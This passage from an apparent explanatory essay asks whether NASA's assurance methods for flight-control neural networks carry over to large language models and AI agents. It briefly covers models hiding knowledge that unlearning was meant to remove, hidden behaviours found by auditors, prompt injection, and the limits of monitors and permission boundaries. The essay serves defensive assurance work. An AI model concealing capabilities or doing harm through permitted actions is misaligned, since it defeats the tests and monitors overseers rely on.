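| Error bounds on a grid | Few inputs | Not met for images | Not met |
| Rule extraction | Structure a person can read | Partly met | Partly met, for individual neurons |
| Novelty detection | A defined normal range | Met if engineers define the operating conditions | Rarely met |
| Stability proofs | A known equation for the aircraft | Met if the network's effect has a limit | Not met for most uses |
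| Limiters and reversion | A bounded numeric command and a safe fallback | Often met | Met only for some actions |
| Tests against requirements | A stated function | Mostly met | Met only for one use at a time |
| Configuration management | Control over data and versions | Met | Depends on the supplier |

### Too many inputs for a grid

With ten values per input, a grid for four inputs has 10,000 points. Peterson and colleagues' pitching-moment network had six inputs, so ten values for each gave a million training examples, which was still practical. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and its grid would have 10¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ points, which is too many even for a computer a trillion times faster.

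Zakrzewski's bounds are also difficult to apply to language models. They require the correct output to change little between neighbouring test points, but changing one word of a question can reverse the right answer. The 2002 guide similarly treated one correct output as evidence that nearby outputs were correct, and recent evidence suggests that this is unsafe for language models.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, and those in a family share the same underlying task but differ in names, wording or layout. They ran each prompt six times and estimated how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

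The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 85.8% of families. When one of the 12 best models had any failure in a family, it usually failed on only one prompt and solved the other three every time. A tester who tried only one of the four prompts would therefore usually have seen no failure.

Repeating the same test would not necessarily have helped. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of answering a prompt correctly at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of doing so all four times, so it was consistently wrong on a few prompts. Rewording the test is more informative for a model like this.

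Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so these figures do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Individual human raters also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original prompts correctly.

Zakrzewski's random tests could work for a model of any size if the test inputs match real use and testers know the right answers. Kelly and colleagues collected 3,264 answers from each model. Even if every answer had been correct and the prompts had matched real use, the researchers could have concluded, with 95% confidence, only that the model fails less than about once in 1,100 answers. At one answer an hour, that limit is still about 90 times the failure rate civil aviation tolerates for major failures.

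### Readable neurons in an unreadable whole

The DCS network flown in early 2003 had 22 cells, few enough that an engineer could read a rule for each one. Researchers have long thought that large networks are different, because a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons are readable. Cammarata examined a language model with 32 billion weights and treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Models with up to trillions of weights gave similar results. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

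Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested such descriptions by using them to predict what neurons do. Given only a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though comparing with random text made the task easier. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with a simulation based on the description, which recovered 73% of the repairable damage. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

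This is more encouraging for rule extraction than most engineers would have expected in 2007, but a reviewer has to understand how a great many neurons work together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active for each token (a word or part of a word) for its predictions to stay almost the same. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

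Reading 286,000 descriptions at one per second would take 79 hours for a single token. If 3% of the neurons could not be explained, as in Cammarata's audits of a different model, that would be about 8,600 neurons, and nobody could approve a flight-critical model on that basis.

A more modest use of rule extraction, showing reviewers where to look, carries over much better. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

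The second result matters for the 2007 guidance's recommendation that engineers specify what a network must not learn, because a model could pass every test of such a requirement while the forbidden knowledge was still in its weights. Developers can filter a language model's training data, but they have no numerical limit for harmful knowledge like the one on a DCS cell's stored correction.

### What counts as normal

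The F-15 novelty detector compared seven numbers with 800 points of normal flight. Engineers can do something similar for a large network with a narrow task. For a taxiing aircraft, they can list the airports, weather and lighting in which it may operate, then look for images that fall outside those conditions. Pullum warns that nobody has a strong guarantee of when a data set is large enough, and that even a large one may not cover all the operating conditions.

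People value a general-purpose model's ability to handle requests that its developers did not list. A detector that rejected every unfamiliar request would leave little reason to use the model. The F-15 team had a milder version of this problem with damaged aircraft.

Developers can instead look for known kinds of harm. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These classifiers may miss kinds of harm that were not among their examples. The West Virginia group tried to avoid this weakness by training only on normal data.

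A model's expressed doubt about its own answer is another possible warning, similar to a wide error bar from the Confidence Tool. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in the agency's software handbook, recommends that AI systems indicate their uncertainty and decline to answer when confidence is low. Kelly and colleagues used another model to look for expressions of doubt in wrong answers. That model found doubt in 39% of the failed cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's, so most wrong answers came without a warning. Kelly and colleagues did not label the correct answers in the same way, so these figures don't show how often such a warning would be a false alarm.

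### Stability without knowing the weights

Proofs about learning inside a network become harder as it grows, but some proofs treat the network as a disturbance, so its internals, including the number of weights, do not matter. Tiwari bounded the tracking error this way. A similar proof could work for a very large network that makes small corrections to a conventional controller, if conventional software limits the network's output.

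The proof still needs an equation for whatever the network acts on. Engineers have an approximate equation for how an aircraft responds to its elevator, but none for how a company's employees will respond to an AI-written report. Pullum lists unknown variables and human behaviour among the difficulties of modelling an AI system's environment. A language model that edits files or sends messages changes its environment, and those changes affect its later inputs. This is feedback, as in a flight controller, but there is usually no equation for calculating a stability margin.

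### Limiting words and actions

The floating limiter worked because the F-15 networks sent angular accelerations, and engineers could calculate which values were dangerous. Text has no comparable range of values. For example, "climb to 6,000 feet" and "climb to 9,000 feet" differ by one character, but only one of them may be safe.

Designers can sometimes restore the condition by restricting the output. If the model fills in an altitude field, ordinary code can check the number against terrain and traffic. If the model can make payments, the code can cap each one at £500. Ten wrong payments of £400 would still get through, so designers would also want to limit the total, much as the F-15 limiter combined a moving window with a fixed outer limit. Neither cap would stop a £400 payment to the wrong person.

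For AI agents, which plan tasks and use other software to carry them out, NASA recommends boundaries on what they may do, human approval for some actions, and "circuit breakers" that respond to safety violations. It also recommends that its engineers be able to return to an earlier version of the model. These sensible precautions closely resemble the authority limiter and reversion. The F-15 pilots had a conventional controller ready to fly the aircraft, but returning to an earlier model does not undo what the newer one has done, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read.

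The safest fallback is often a person. An air traffic controller who gets no useful answer from AMPLIFY can presumably search the documents directly. A plausible wrong answer is harder to handle because the controller has to notice the mistake first.

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, raise a similar concern about engineers. They surveyed 14 works that proposed using language models to write safety arguments, find objections to them or turn them into formal logic. In one test, researchers asked a model for objections to 58 statements about the safety of the Large Hadron Collider and reported that it fully identified more than half of the objections people had written. Graydon and Lehman note that models in such tests may have seen the published examples in training. They found no evidence that the ability extended to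 complete safety arguments in any field.

The survey dates from May 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. A better model could score higher on such tests, but a higher score would not show whether engineers can supervise it well. Graydon and Lehman note that checking a model's argument is a different task from writing one, and that nobody knows how well people do the checking. A project that names human review as its safeguard should therefore test the reviewers as well as the model.

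### Knowing the right answer

All the testing methods need an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is right. The fuel gauge had one because a simulation gave the true mass of fuel. Pullum cites a survey in which engineers named the lack of an oracle as one of the main difficulties with machine learning.

A large network can still have a clear function. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the FAA's overarching properties to a Level A system for aligning an aircraft with a runway. Engineers can at least specify where the aircraft should be, but no equivalent specification covers everything people might use a general-purpose model for.

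Pullum suggests metamorphic testing as a partial solution. Testers change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, so they can find mistakes without knowing the correct output. For example, if they mirror a taxiway image, TaxiNet's estimates should keep their size but change sign. However, a faulty network that always output zero would pass this test, so metamorphic tests can supplement tests with known answers but not replace them.

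NASA also recommends comparing several outputs from the same model, which catches an error only if the outputs disagree. Kelly and colleagues found that, on average, about half of the shortfall in their 16-answer measure came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries.

Engineers can write requirements for a general-purpose model if they restrict it to one use, such as finding the passage in a manual that answers a controller's question. They can then collect questions, agree on the right passages and set a permitted error rate. This helps with the FAA's "intent" property but leaves much of the difficulty with "innocuity", because the model's unneeded abilities remain in its weights. For example, the model might treat text in a retrieved document as an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection.

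### Records of what the engineers tested

Configuration management carries over more easily than most of the technical methods. The 2007 guidance extended it from code to training data and weights. NASA now recommends also applying it to prompts, retrieved documents, an agent's tools and the data used to evaluate the agent.

These records also matter because a language model can behave differently from one use to the next, even if its weights are as fixed as the fuel gauge's. Its answer can depend on earlier messages and on documents retrieved that day, and many systems choose words partly at random. To reproduce a fault, engineers therefore need some of the history they would need for a network that learned in flight.

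If another company supplies the model, the project may not have the training data or be able to control when the model changes. Engineers can isolate each version and repeat their tests before switching, as NASA recommends. But they could not use training records to find a mistake like the wrong engine nozzles unless the supplier shared those records.

### The case for bounding the system

The best argument for applying NASA's work to newer models is that engineers do not have to understand a component completely if they can limit the harm it does. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) takes this approach, putting layers of protection around the learned component, and extends it to large language models. A monitor that keeps an aircraft within 8 metres of a taxiway's centre line can work the same way whether the network steering it has ten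 weights or a trillion. If the monitor has its own position sensor and the aircraft can stop safely, engineers do not need a new theory of how the AI works each time it improves.

The argument against it is that those two "ifs" may not hold for open-ended work. Engineers may be unable to state what the monitor should prevent, and there may be no safe number or action to fall back on. A monitor can check that an AI agent stays within its permissions, but the agent may still cause harm using only permitted actions. Alves and colleagues found it daunting to define "safe flight" completely, and flight is much narrower than the range of things people do with language models.

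A second AI model could judge the decisions that ordinary code cannot, but it might make the same mistakes as the first. In one of Kelly and colleagues' spatial reasoning families, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The family's other three prompts produced 11 failures in total. The researchers had chosen prompts that models found difficult, which probably increased the overlap. Even so, multiplying two models' failure rates, as if they failed independently, could make the pair look much safer than it is.

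The argument for limits and monitors is convincing when a general-purpose model has a narrow role in a system with measurable limits, but weak when the model replaces a pilot's or engineer's judgement. Even for narrow roles, NASA currently recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case, and states that "no provable means yet exists" to certify AI for such uses. A project team seeking an exception has to explain why it needs AI in that role and whether anything else will check the AI's actions.
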